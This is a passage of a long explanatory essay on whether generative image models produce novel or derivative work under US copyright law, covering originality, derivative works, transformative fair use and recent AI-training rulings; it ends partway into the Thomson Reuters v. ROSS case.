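# Can generative image models produce novel work, or only derivative work? Copyright's transformative-use standard and systems that learn from images

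## What do "novel", "derivative" and "transformative" mean?

An image model is a program that learns from many captioned pictures and then produces new pictures from a text request. Two of the best known, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, learned from enormous collections of pictures that their developers took from the internet. Many of those pictures are still under copyright, which gives authors control over the copying of their work for a limited time. Artists and photo agencies have sued, and much of the argument is about whether the models' pictures are new works or reworkings of old ones. "Original", "derivative" and "transformative" each have an everyday sense and a legal sense, and the two can conflict. "Novel" has an everyday sense but almost no legal force in copyright.

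Developers of an image model first collect training data, the pictures and captions from which the model will learn. *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (Sag, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion was trained on around 2.3 billion captioned images. Developers usually keep copies of the training data on their own machines, which already implicates the copyright owner's exclusive right of reproduction. Training then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings in the program until it does well at a task involving those pictures. In a diffusion model, the most common kind, the task is to remove noise (random speckle) that the developers have added to a picture, using the caption as a guide. When a user later types a request, the prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits the words, the output. The model doesn't look up an old picture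 and edit it at any step, but all its settings got their values from old pictures, so people on either side can describe the process truthfully in a way that makes their own conclusion sound obvious.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the particular way an author has expressed an idea, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, excludes from protection "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Anyone may therefore paint a fox asleep in a library, but they may not simply copy one painter's particular fox, with the same pose, shelves and lighting. Subjects and styles are also unprotected, which matters for image models because people often ask them for pictures in someone else's style.

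Copyright does not protect facts either, so copying them is not infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas phone company, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published larger regional directories, asked for a licence, was refused, and copied the listings anyway. Of the 46,878 white-pages entries in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts and an alphabetical list of them lacks even a trace of creativity, so Feist had taken nothing that Rural owned.

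Much the same is true of image models. Someone may prove that a model learned from a certain picture, or even that a feature of the picture appears in an output, without showing that the artist could own that feature.

### Original does not mean new

A work must be original to be copyrighted. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist*, this means that the author created it independently instead of copying it, and that it has at least a minimal degree of creativity, which most works easily have. "Originality does not signify novelty," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Court. She gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, compose identical poems. Both poems are original, though neither is novel. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act had already said that the standard does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit.

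The example of the two poets comes from an older one by Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York. *Learned Hand's Copyright Law* (Balganesh, 2024) credits him with creating the most important parts of American copyright law by the 1950s. In *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al.* (1936), the owners of a play sued the film company MGM. MGM had filled the record with earlier works that used the same dramatic incidents, as if no one could own an old story. Hand answered that this confused copyright with patents. If a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew "by some magic", he would be its author and could stop others from copying his version, though they could still copy Keats's.

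The right is correspondingly weak. Hand's imaginary poet has no claim against people who copy Keats, or against someone who independently writes the same lines, because only copying his poem would infringe. A patent, by contrast, requires an inventor to be first, but then lets them stop even rivals who develop the same invention independently.

Jerome Frank, a colleague of Hand's on the same court, applied this idea to pictures. Alfred Bell, a publisher, held copyrights in mezzotints, a kind of engraving, made after paintings in the public domain. Catalda copied the engravings and argued that reproductions of old paintings were not inventive enough to protect. Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.*, rejected this argument. The first Congress had passed separate patent and copyright statutes in 1790, and had demanded far more of inventors than of mapmakers. "Original",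 Frank wrote, means only that the work "owes its origin" to its author, who has to add only a variation that isn't "merely trivial". Even an accidental variation can qualify, such as one caused by a copyist's bad eyesight or the jolt from a clap of thunder. Several people can also hold valid copyrights in identical works, provided none of them copied another.

So originality depends on a picture's history, and a court can treat two identical pictures differently. A court usually has to infer whether a human illustrator saw the earlier picture. A model's training data would settle the equivalent question, but only if the developer kept a record and disclosed it, and some developers keep this information private. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Beryl Howell listed as an open question how courts should assess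 the originality of a picture when the system used to make it may have trained on unknown works.

Even a confirmed match in the training data would not prove that the likeness came from it. Hand argued that a playwright's denial of copying becomes more plausible when the playwright had access to other material that would have served equally well. Similarly, a generated image of a sunset over a pier may closely resemble one photograph and resemble ten thousand others almost as closely.

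### Substantial similarity and derivative works

Every artist borrows something from others, so the law needs a threshold. That threshold, called substantial similarity, is the degree of likeness in protected expression at which copying becomes infringement. Likeness in ideas, facts or style does not count, because copyright does not protect them. Congress did not set a numerical threshold, and judges and juries mostly decide by comparing the works by eye.

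Section 101 of the U.S. Copyright Act defines a derivative work as a work based upon one or more earlier works, such as a translation, film version, art reproduction, abridgment or any other form that recasts, transforms or adapts the original. Although "derivative" is an insult in ordinary speech, the legal term is neutral and covers many admired films. The copyright owner of the earlier work has the exclusive right to make or license derivative versions. A derivative work can also be original and have its own copyright.

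In section 103, Congress limited that second copyright to what the later author added and left the status of the older material unchanged. Bell's mezzotints, for example, derived from the paintings but were original in what the engravers did with them. If the later author used the older material unlawfully, no part of the work that uses it is protected. The House committee gave the example of an unauthorised translation of a novel, which gets no copyright at all. But borrowing without permission can be lawful, and the notes in the U.S. Code make explicit that a version made without consent can still qualify for copyright if the borrowing was fair use.

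According to *The Right to Prepare Derivative Work*, a plaintiff claiming that a work is an unauthorized derivative has to prove the same elements as in an ordinary claim of copying. The defendant must have copied protected elements of the earlier work, and the result must be substantially similar to it. A common argument against image models relies on the words "based upon" and holds that every output is a derivative work of all the training data because it depends on all of it. If the paper is right, causal dependence on 2.3 billion pictures isn't enough by itself, and the plaintiff has to point to a particular picture and to particular features of it.

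### Fair use, and the word "transformative"

Even a close copy can be lawful under fair use, the United States defence that excuses some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Israel, Singapore and South Korea, among others, have adopted versions of it. Under section 107 of the U.S. Copyright Act, a court weighs four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education. The second is the nature of the copied work, with factual works generally more open to use than imaginative ones. The third is how much the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole. The fourth is the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value.

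The House committee thought a list like this was the best anyone could do, because no generally applicable definition of fair use was possible and courts would have to decide each case on its own facts. The committee also declined to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change", with photocopiers among the technologies it had in mind.

Whether a use is "transformative" is part of the fair-use factor on the purpose and character of the use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a Warhol portrait based on another artist's photograph, the Supreme Court described a transformative use as one with a further purpose or different character from the original's, and said this was a matter of degree. But section 101 of the Copyright Act also uses the word "transformed" to define a derivative work. If any transformation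 excused copying, the owner's right over derivative works would mean very little. The Court therefore required a transformative use to go beyond the amount of change that makes something a derivative work. For example, a film of a novel transforms the novel in the section 101 sense, but the studio still needs a licence.

### Five questions inside "is it novel?"

Someone who asks whether a machine's picture is novel may have any of these in mind:

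1. Is it *new to the data*? It is if no training picture is a near-copy of it. This is a matter of comparing the output with the collection, and no law comes into it.
2. Is it *original in law*? It is if its author made it independently, with a minimal creative spark. (United States law also requires the author to be human.)
3. Is it *non-infringing*? It is if it copies no protected expression to the point of substantial similarity, or if a defence such as fair use covers the copying.
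4. Is it *transformative*? This one is about what somebody does with the borrowed material, and whether that has a further purpose or a different character.
5. Is it *unprecedented*? It is if nobody has ever made a picture of that kind.

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished two kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, in addition, nobody has had it before. An unprecedented picture is new in the historical sense. Patents require historical novelty, but copyright requires only something close to the psychological kind, which is why Hand's second author of the Grecian Urn gets a copyright despite writing more than a century after Keats.

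Being new to the data roughly corresponds to Boden's psychological newness, with the training data standing in for everything a person has seen. It is a weaker property than being unprecedented, because an output can be unlike every training picture and still match a drawing that nobody ever scanned. An unprecedented output must be new to the data, though, since a near-copy of a training picture has a precedent in that picture.

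Suppose an illustrator publishes a children's book about a heron that wears a cracked monocle and a patched yellow raincoat and always leans to the left. An image model is later trained on the book's pages. A user asks the model for this heron conducting an orchestra of teapots on a melting glacier, and the model produces that scene, including the heron's monocle, raincoat and lean.

The output is new relative to the training data, which includes many pictures of herons but none close to the whole scene. Presumably, no one had made such a picture before.

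The image probably still infringes. A heron in a raincoat is an idea, and anyone can use it. But the monocle, the patches and the lean, drawn the way the illustrator drew them, are expression, and the model got them from the book. The added teapots don't change that, because infringement depends on what the copier took.

The heron is not original, but the teapots and the glacier are, because they take nothing from the book and show far more than a spark of creativity. If a person had painted the scene with the illustrator's permission, it would be both a derivative work and an original one, and the painter's copyright would cover what they added. Without permission, the painter would have no copyright in any part that uses the heron. But no person painted this picture, and in *Thaler* Howell held that a picture made with no human involvement has no copyright. It is a further question whether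 typing a sentence about teapots is enough involvement.

Whether the picture is transformative depends partly on how it is used. If the user prints it on birthday cards and sells them next to the illustrator's own cards, it serves much the same purpose as the original. If a critic runs it beside an essay making fun of the book's sentimental hero, it comments on the original, and the case for fair use is much stronger. If that defence succeeds, the critic's use does not infringe.

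If someone asks a model for a red apple on a white plate, the output won't be unprecedented, because people have made that picture thousands of times. But it also won't infringe copyright unless it closely follows one photographer's picture.

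## How does a court decide that a use is transformative?

The word "transformative" does not appear in section 107. It came from Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, after an appeals court had disagreed with two of his fair-use rulings. In *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), Leval admitted that his own decisions hadn't followed a consistent theory, and he thought other judges' decisions hadn't either. Judges reacted to each set of facts by intuition, so writers and publishers could only guess how a dispute would come out.

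Leval started from the purpose of copyright, which gives authors exclusive rights so that they will produce things that benefit the public. He believed that a borrower's use should be justified by the same purpose, and that this depends mainly on whether, and how far, the use is transformative. A transformative use must employ the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Fair use is meant to protect borrowers who treat the original as raw material for "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings", not those who merely repackage it.

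The "or" in Leval's phrase "in a different manner or for a different purpose" has caused a lot of trouble. If a different manner is enough, an artist who gives a photograph a new look has a strong claim, but if the purpose has to differ, the new look may count for very little. Leval's own examples support both readings. Most involved a distinct purpose, such as criticising a work or proving a fact, but he also listed "symbolism, aesthetic declarations, and innumerable other uses".

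Leval was stricter about how much transformation could excuse. He had once approved a biography of J. D. Salinger that quoted the novelist's letters, because the book as a whole was instructive. By 1990 he thought this was partly a mistake, since the biographer had taken some passages only because they made good reading. He concluded that courts should judge each borrowing separately, and that even a transformative one could fail as fair use if the borrower took too much. He warned that makers of derivative works might claim an absolute right to borrow because they had transformed the original.

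### A rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman"

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Leval's term four years later, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose members included Luther Campbell, recorded a version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", a 1964 ballad by Roy Orbison and William Dees. The group's manager offered the publisher, Acuff-Rose, credit and a fee. Acuff-Rose refused, but the group released the song anyway and sold nearly a quarter of a million copies before the publisher sued. Their version kept the ballad's first line and opening bass riff, but described a hairy woman, a bald woman and an unfaithful woman instead of a pretty one.

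An appeals court ruled for Acuff-Rose, largely because the song was commercial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter wrote that the first factor depends on whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something with a further purpose or different character, altering the original with "new expression, meaning, or message". He added that the more transformative the new work is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

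Souter also distinguished parody from satire. A parodist comments on the copied work and has to copy some of it for the audience to understand the joke, whereas a satirist uses the work to mock something else and so has to justify the borrowing. If the new work doesn't criticize the old one, and the borrower only wanted publicity or a way around "the drudgery in working up something fresh", the case for fair use weakens and may disappear. But Souter allowed in a footnote that targeting the original matters less when there is little risk that the new work will replace it in the market.

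Souter's threshold for parody was whether a parodic character "may reasonably be perceived". A work can meet this threshold even if the artist doesn't label it a parody and the judge doesn't find it funny.

The Court also said that copyright law gives no remedy when a parody ridicules a song so effectively that nobody wants to buy it any more. The law is concerned with buyers who take the new work instead of the old one. 2 Live Crew had presented no evidence about whether their parody would hurt sales of an ordinary, non-parody rap version, so the Court sent the case back. It held only that the song might be fair use, though people often remember the decision as holding that it was, and SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, describes it that way.

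Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the opinion but worried about its consequences. He wrote that almost any modern remake of an old song can pass for a comment on how naive the original was. He didn't want fair use to protect people who "place the characters from a familiar work in novel or eccentric poses". That fairly describes the heron conducting teapots and much of what people ask image models to draw.

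### Thirty works by Richard Prince

Lower courts mostly took up the "new expression" part of Campbell. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, went furthest in *Cariou v. Prince* (2013). The photographer Patrick Cariou spent six years among Rastafarians in Jamaica and published his black-and-white portraits and landscapes in the book *Yes Rasta*. Richard Prince, an artist who builds his work out of other people's images, bought copies, then tore out, enlarged, tinted and painted over the photographs to make large collages. Cariou sued, claiming that thirty of them infringed his copyright.

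The trial judge thought that a transformative work had to comment on the original in some way. Prince had testified that he didn't "really have a message" and wasn't interested in what Cariou had meant, so the judge ruled against him and ordered him to hand over the unsold works.

The Second Circuit reversed. It held that a new work doesn't have to comment on the old one, and that Prince's failure to explain himself wasn't decisive, because what matters is how the work appears to a reasonable observer. The judges compared the collages with the photographs and found Cariou's pictures serene and deliberately composed, and Prince's "crude and jarring". On that basis they held that twenty-five of the thirty collages were transformative and made fair use of the photographs.

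The Second Circuit couldn't decide whether the other five works were transformative and sent them back to the trial court. In *Graduation*, for example, Prince had painted blue lozenges over a man's eyes and mouth and pasted a guitar across his body, but Cariou's portrait was still plainly visible. The Supreme Court declined to hear Cariou's appeal in November 2013 (Herrick, *The Transformation of Fair Use After Prince v. Cariou*, 2014), and the parties settled before anyone ruled on the five, which were the closest cases.

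The market evidence also favoured Prince. Cariou had earned a little over $8,000 from his book and had sold four prints, all to acquaintances, while Prince had sold eight of the works for $10,480,000. The judges concluded that the two men had different audiences and that Prince had not taken any of Cariou's customers. This part of the decision is easier to defend than the side-by-side comparison, which depended on two judges' impressions of the works. The third judge, J. Clifford Wallace, dissented in part. He didn't think appeals judges should make that comparison and would have sent all the works back to the trial court.

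### Why any change cannot be enough

Treating a new look as transformative is a problem because derivative works usually have one too. Congress used the word "transformed" when it defined derivative works in 1976, but the fair-use section had no similar word, so nobody saw a conflict. Leval later chose "transformative" to describe a kind of fair use, and the Supreme Court adopted it. Nearly the same word then described both the works an owner controls and the uses others may make for free. Balganesh and Menell (2024) call this a "semantic collision" in *Going "Beyond" Mere Transformation*.

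If new expression or a new aesthetic were enough to make a use transformative, a film studio could adapt a novel without a licence by pointing to its actors, music and camera work. Copyright owners would control only versions that add nothing, and the separate right of reproduction already covers those copies.

The judges in *Cariou* partly recognized this problem. They said that cosmetic changes wouldn't always be enough, and that a book of plot summaries of a television show is not transformative. But they gave no way to tell a derivative transformation from a fair one beyond looking at the works. Balganesh and Menell think that a series of decisions from 2006 onwards had reduced all four factors to whether the new work "transformed" the old. They list *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation* (2014), from the federal appeals court in Chicago, among the cases in which judges openly acknowledged the conflict.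 In 2015 Leval himself conceded that calling a work transformed "does nothing to distinguish a fair use from a derivative".

The Second Circuit backed away from *Cariou* in the Warhol case in 2021. According to Above the Law's *A Copy Is a Copy Even If Warhol Is the Copyist* (2021), the judges described *Cariou* as the "high-water mark" of their recognition of transformative works. They also held that whether a use is transformative can't depend on an artist's stated intent or on the impression a critic or judge takes from the work, as IPWatchdog's *Second Circuit Delivers Blow for Fair Use in Warhol's Prince Photograph Case* (2021) reports. This holding is hard to reconcile with the court's approach in *Cariou*.

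### Orange Prince

The photograph at issue in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* is a black-and-white studio portrait of the musician Prince, which Lynn Goldsmith took in 1981 on commission from *Newsweek*. In 1984 she licensed it to *Vanity Fair* for one-time use as an "artist reference for an illustration". The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen from the photograph. *Vanity Fair* ran the silkscreen with an article about Prince, credited Goldsmith for the source photograph, and paid her $400.

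Warhol made fifteen more works from the same picture. After Prince died in 2016, *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, Condé Nast, asked the Warhol Foundation about reusing the purple portrait for a commemorative magazine, then learned of the others and chose an orange one for the cover. Condé Nast paid the Foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing. She didn't know the other works existed until she saw the cover. When she complained, the Foundation sued her for a ruling that it had not infringed or that its use was fair, and she counterclaimed.

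The trial judge sided with the Foundation, but the Second Circuit sided with Goldsmith. The Supreme Court considered only the first fair-use factor, and only for the 2016 licence to Condé Nast. It ruled for Goldsmith by seven votes to two, and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make, show or sell the series.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor first compared the purposes of the two pictures. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's silkscreen were both portraits of Prince that a magazine could use to illustrate a story about him, and the Foundation had licensed its picture for money. When the two purposes are the same or very similar and the new use is commercial, she wrote, the first factor will probably go against the borrower unless there is some other justification for the copying. The Foundation said that Warhol had turned a realistic portrait into an icon and was commenting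 on the dehumanising effects of celebrity. Sotomayor was willing to assume that a viewer could see the iconic quality. But the comment had no bearing on Goldsmith's photograph, and it wasn't enough that copying the photograph helped Warhol make it.

The Court preserved the owner's right over derivative works by focusing on whether the new use has a different purpose. A new meaning or message is still relevant, but mainly as evidence of that difference. In Balganesh and Menell's reading, a court looks for a distinct purpose and a justification independent of the transformation itself, then weighs both against how commercial the use is. They disclose that they are not neutral, since they had proposed much the same test to the Court in a brief with Jane Ginsburg.

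Sotomayor contrasted Warhol's use of Goldsmith's photograph with his paintings of Campbell's soup cans. In those paintings he also copied a copyrighted work, the soup label, and changed it less than he changed the photograph. But the company uses its label to sell soup, while Warhol used it to comment on consumer culture, and the label was itself a target of that comment. The paintings don't substitute for the label. Because the purposes differ and Warhol had a reason to copy that label in particular, the first factor would be much more favorable to him.

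Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts. In her view, Warhol turned a frail and vulnerable man into a larger-than-life product of the celebrity machine by cropping the neck and torso out of the photograph, straightening the tilted head, removing the middle greys and adding flat orange. She also argued that painters have always reworked each other's art. Titian's *Venus of Urbino* owes a great deal to Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, and Manet's *Olympia* to Titian's. Her question "If Warhol does not get credit for transformative copying, who will?" opens IPWatchdog's *Dissent Says SCOTUS Ruling Against Warhol Foundation on Fair Use Will 'Stifle Creativity'* (2023).

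Her strongest argument concerns how general a description of purpose should be.

In *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, Kagan argued in dissent that the two portraits of Prince did not serve the same purpose, because a magazine editor would not flip a coin to choose between them. Sotomayor replied that even if the purpose were described more narrowly, as illustrating a story about Prince with a portrait that shows him somewhat differently, it would not be different enough for a commercial licence of this kind. Neither justice gave a rule for how narrowly to describe a purpose, and a judge who describes it narrowly enough can make almost any two uses look distinct. On the facts, though, Goldsmith had the better case. *Vanity Fair* had paid her in 1984 to use her photograph as the basis for an artist's portrait in the magazine, so the Warhol Foundation was selling into a market that she was already in.

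Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Ochoa (2023) titled his paper *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*. The digital-rights group EFF was less worried, because the majority had expressly reaffirmed *Campbell*.

Judge Leval gave a useful later reading of the standard in the Second Circuit's *Romanova v. Amilus Inc.* (2025). A subscription website had copied Jana Romanova's photograph of a woman with two pet snakes into an article about the growing number of pet photographs online. The trial judge thought this gave the picture a new message. Leval disagreed because the website had only stated that there was a trend, and copying the photograph did nothing to show it. A borrower can't make a copy transformative just by writing something next to it. Leval also read the Warhol decision as requiring every borrower to justify the copying, with parody as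 one example of a justification. In his reading, the decision also brought the risk of substitution into the first factor, while courts had previously left it to the fourth.

### Three uses of one photograph

Suppose a photographer earns a living by licensing a solemn portrait of a lighthouse keeper to travel magazines, and three people copy it without permission. In each case, a court would identify the particular use, compare its purpose with the photograph's, and ask whether there was a reason to copy this picture rather than another. It would then weigh its findings against the commercial nature of the use and the other three fair-use factors.

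The first is a cartoonist, who redraws the portrait with the same pose and heavy sky but has the keeper gazing nobly at a phone with no signal. The cartoon mocks the photograph's solemnity, so it has a different purpose, and it works only if readers recognise the original. The cartoonist sells it, but that counts for less when the justification is this strong. Nobody running an article on lighthouses would use the cartoon instead of the photograph. It is probably fair use. If the cartoonist had borrowed the portrait only to mock phone companies, the cartoon would be satire, and the cartoonist would need some other reason for using this photograph.

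The second is an illustrator, who traces the portrait, redoes it in flat orange and navy like an old railway poster, and sells it to a travel magazine. The result looks much less like the photograph than the cartoon does, but it is a portrait of a lighthouse keeper, sold to illustrate an article about lighthouses, and it doesn't comment on the photograph. The illustrator could have hired a model or licensed the photograph. The first factor goes against the illustrator, and the fourth probably does too, because the photographer could have sold the magazine either the photograph or the right to adapt it. The illustrator might well have won under the approach in *Cariou*. If the illustrator hung the same picture in a gallery, the Warhol decision wouldn't settle the matter, because the Court limited itself to the magazine licence.

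The third is a search engine, which copies the entire photograph, shrinks it, and shows the small version as a link to the photographer's website. It adds no expression, yet of the three uses, only the parody might be legally safer. Leval in *Romanova* cites two decisions from the federal appeals court in California, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), that found thumbnails like this fair. The thumbnails helped people find the originals and were too small and coarse to replace them as decoration.

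So the unaltered picture has a strong claim to be transformative, and the one whose appearance changed most has the weakest. Recent cases fit this pattern. Miller Johnson's *But Your Honor, They Didn't Transform Anything* (2025) describes the Second Circuit's ruling that the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made fair use of videos by George Santos, a former congressman, when he aired them to mock him. In April 2026, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit* (2026), the same court held that a trial judge was wrong to rule for a hip-hop news outlet at the outset of a case over its repost of a video of Michael Jordan breaking up a fight. Viewers could have watched the repost instead of finding and paying for the videographer's own video.

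### A picture that nobody meant

All of these borrowers knew what they were copying, and a court could see what they did with it. Suppose instead that a user asks an image model for an old lighthouse keeper at dusk, and the output closely follows the photograph. If the output copied no protected expression, there would be no infringement to excuse. If it did, a court would have trouble identifying the purpose of the copying, because the model has no purpose of its own, the user may never have seen the photograph, and the company that runs the model doesn't know what the output is for.

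The nearest thing to a precedent for an image model's lack of intention is the case of Richard Prince, who testified that he had no message. The Second Circuit didn't hold this against him, and the Supreme Court has since called fair use an objective inquiry into what someone does with a work, as opposed to what they intended. So a lack of intention doesn't necessarily defeat a fair use claim. But when a model has just produced a picture, nobody has used it yet. The person who requested it may print it in a magazine, turn it into a joke or delete it, and whether the use is transformative could depend on which they do, even though the copy exists from the start.

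A court could look to the company's purpose instead, which is the same for every user, namely to supply pictures on request. That is roughly how the thumbnail cases worked, since the judges didn't need to know why anyone was searching. But a thumbnail is a poor substitute for a photograph, and a full-size generated picture may be a very good one. (The company's copying of the photograph for training is a separate use, with a separate argument about its purpose.)

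If nobody can establish the purpose of a use, the burden of proof probably decides the case. Fair use is a defence, so whoever relies on it has to justify the copying. In 1994, 2 Live Crew couldn't win outright because they had no evidence on one part of the market, and an unexplained near-copy starts from a worse position than theirs.

The justification is the hardest part to supply afterwards, because someone who has never seen the lighthouse photograph can't have needed it to make a point. But suppose the user posts the output as a joke about self-important portraits, and people who know the photograph take it as a parody of that photograph. Souter required only that a parody be reasonably perceptible, and did not require a label. But Leval reasoned in *Romanova* that the copying itself has to convey the message, and that a caption can't add it later. None of these judges had to decide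 whether someone can parody a work they have never heard of.

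## Is it the training or the finished picture that must be transformative?

Under the Warhol decision, a court looks at each use separately, so it must identify the disputed copying before it can assess its purpose. With an image model, that could be the copies the developer made for training, the trained model itself, or the output.

Nobody seriously disputes that the developer makes the training copies, so the developer's purpose counts.

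Developers generally deny that a trained model is a copy of anything, but the question is disputed. If it is a copy, the developer made it, and everyone who passes it on makes another. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, let the public download the model's settings, so there would be many copies. Midjourney, by contrast, keeps its model on its own servers and sells access.

When an output is a copy, the copier could be the user who typed the prompt or the company whose computers ran it. American courts usually hold someone directly liable for a copy only if they did something deliberate to make it. In 2008, for example, the Second Circuit held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the copies when they set a recorder in the company's building to record a programme. An AI company can argue that its users likewise make the copies when they enter prompts. But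 a customer who records Tuesday's film knows what the copy will be, whereas someone who types "old lighthouse keeper at dusk" hasn't chosen to copy any photograph. And if the user runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer, the model's developer takes no part in making that output.

### Two rulings about books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on the use of books to train large language models, which learn from text and generate more of it. Both ruled for the developer on the training itself, though Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fair Use and AI Training* that each judge ruled on the facts of his case.

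In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, whose language model Claude had learned from their books. Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and wrote that they had trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different", according to IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025).

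The authors had made this easier for Alsup by not claiming that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users to prevent that. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend describes the decision as resting on findings that Claude neither reproduces the books nor displaces demand for them. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

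Alsup also distinguished training from Anthropic's other uses of books. He allowed the company's scanning of print books it had bought because, according to his summary of the ruling (posted in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025)), it only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from another pirate collection in 2022, according to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*. It kept pirated copies in a permanent library even after deciding not to train on them again, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

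In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup also called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company immediately uses the copies for a transformative purpose and then throws them away, but said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed his views on training or piracy.

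The other case was *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Chhabria, 2025), in which thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the use was highly transformative. People read the books for entertainment or instruction, while Meta copied them to build a tool for tasks such as drafting emails, translating and writing code. Meta's expert tried to make Llama reproduce the books and never got more than about fifty words from any of them.

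*Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (Chauvet and Lam, 2025) explains that because the use was so transformative, the writers suing Meta had to win decisively on the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but fifty words were too few to matter. They also argued that Meta should have paid for a training licence. Judge Chhabria thought this was circular, because every unlicensed use costs the owner a licence fee for that use, and the question was whether Meta needed a licence at all.

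### Competition from works that copy nothing

Chhabria was much more interested in market dilution, a harm that the authors had barely mentioned. A person with a language model can produce huge numbers of books that compete with human ones without copying a sentence from them. Chhabria thought this would affect ordinary romances and spy novels more than the books of a famous writer.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's fair-use index entry, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the judge considered this "indirect substitution" highly relevant to such disputes, but the authors suing Meta had not done enough to raise it. He ruled for Meta, apparently with some reluctance. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reports his remark that training on copyrighted works would probably be illegal in most cases because of dilution. The remark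 was not necessary to the result, so it is not binding. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*, he repeatedly stressed that the ruling should not be read as a finding that Meta's training was lawful.

Suppose a photographer sells 200 lighthouse pictures a year to magazines, and after an image model comes out she sells 60. None of the generated lighthouses looks like hers. Alsup would probably not count the 140 lost sales as market harm. He compared authors' complaints about competing works to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write leads to competing books. Chhabria would count the lost sales if she could prove that the model caused them. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless works with very little time or effort.

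The objection to dilution is that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition as such. A rival photographer could learn from the same pictures, shoot a thousand lighthouses and legally ruin her business. The Supreme Court had also refused to count some real losses in the 2 Live Crew case. But the fourth factor concerns the effect of a use that did involve copying, and its wording doesn't limit that effect to sales lost to copies. I think the objection is strong but not decisive, because the developer, unlike the rival photographer, made a digital copy of the whole portfolio.

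She would also have to show that training on copyrighted pictures caused her to lose sales. If she would have lost the same 140 sales to a model trained only on licensed and public-domain photographs, the copying did not cause the loss.

The Copyright Office had taken a similar position a month before the two rulings, in the training part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It expected training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection to be transformative in many cases, but thought the degree depended on what the developer then did with the model. It considered training most transformative for research models that nobody uses to make rival works, and least transformative for models whose outputs closely resemble the works they learned from. It also accepted the market dilution theory, while conceding that the theory was new. The Office released the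 report as a pre-publication version, and courts don't have to follow it.

The theory is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is overseeing a large group of combined lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several briefs argue against market dilution and that OpenAI has quoted twenty that support fair use, including one from the US government.

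### A search engine that learned from headnotes

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to find court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million public-domain opinions.

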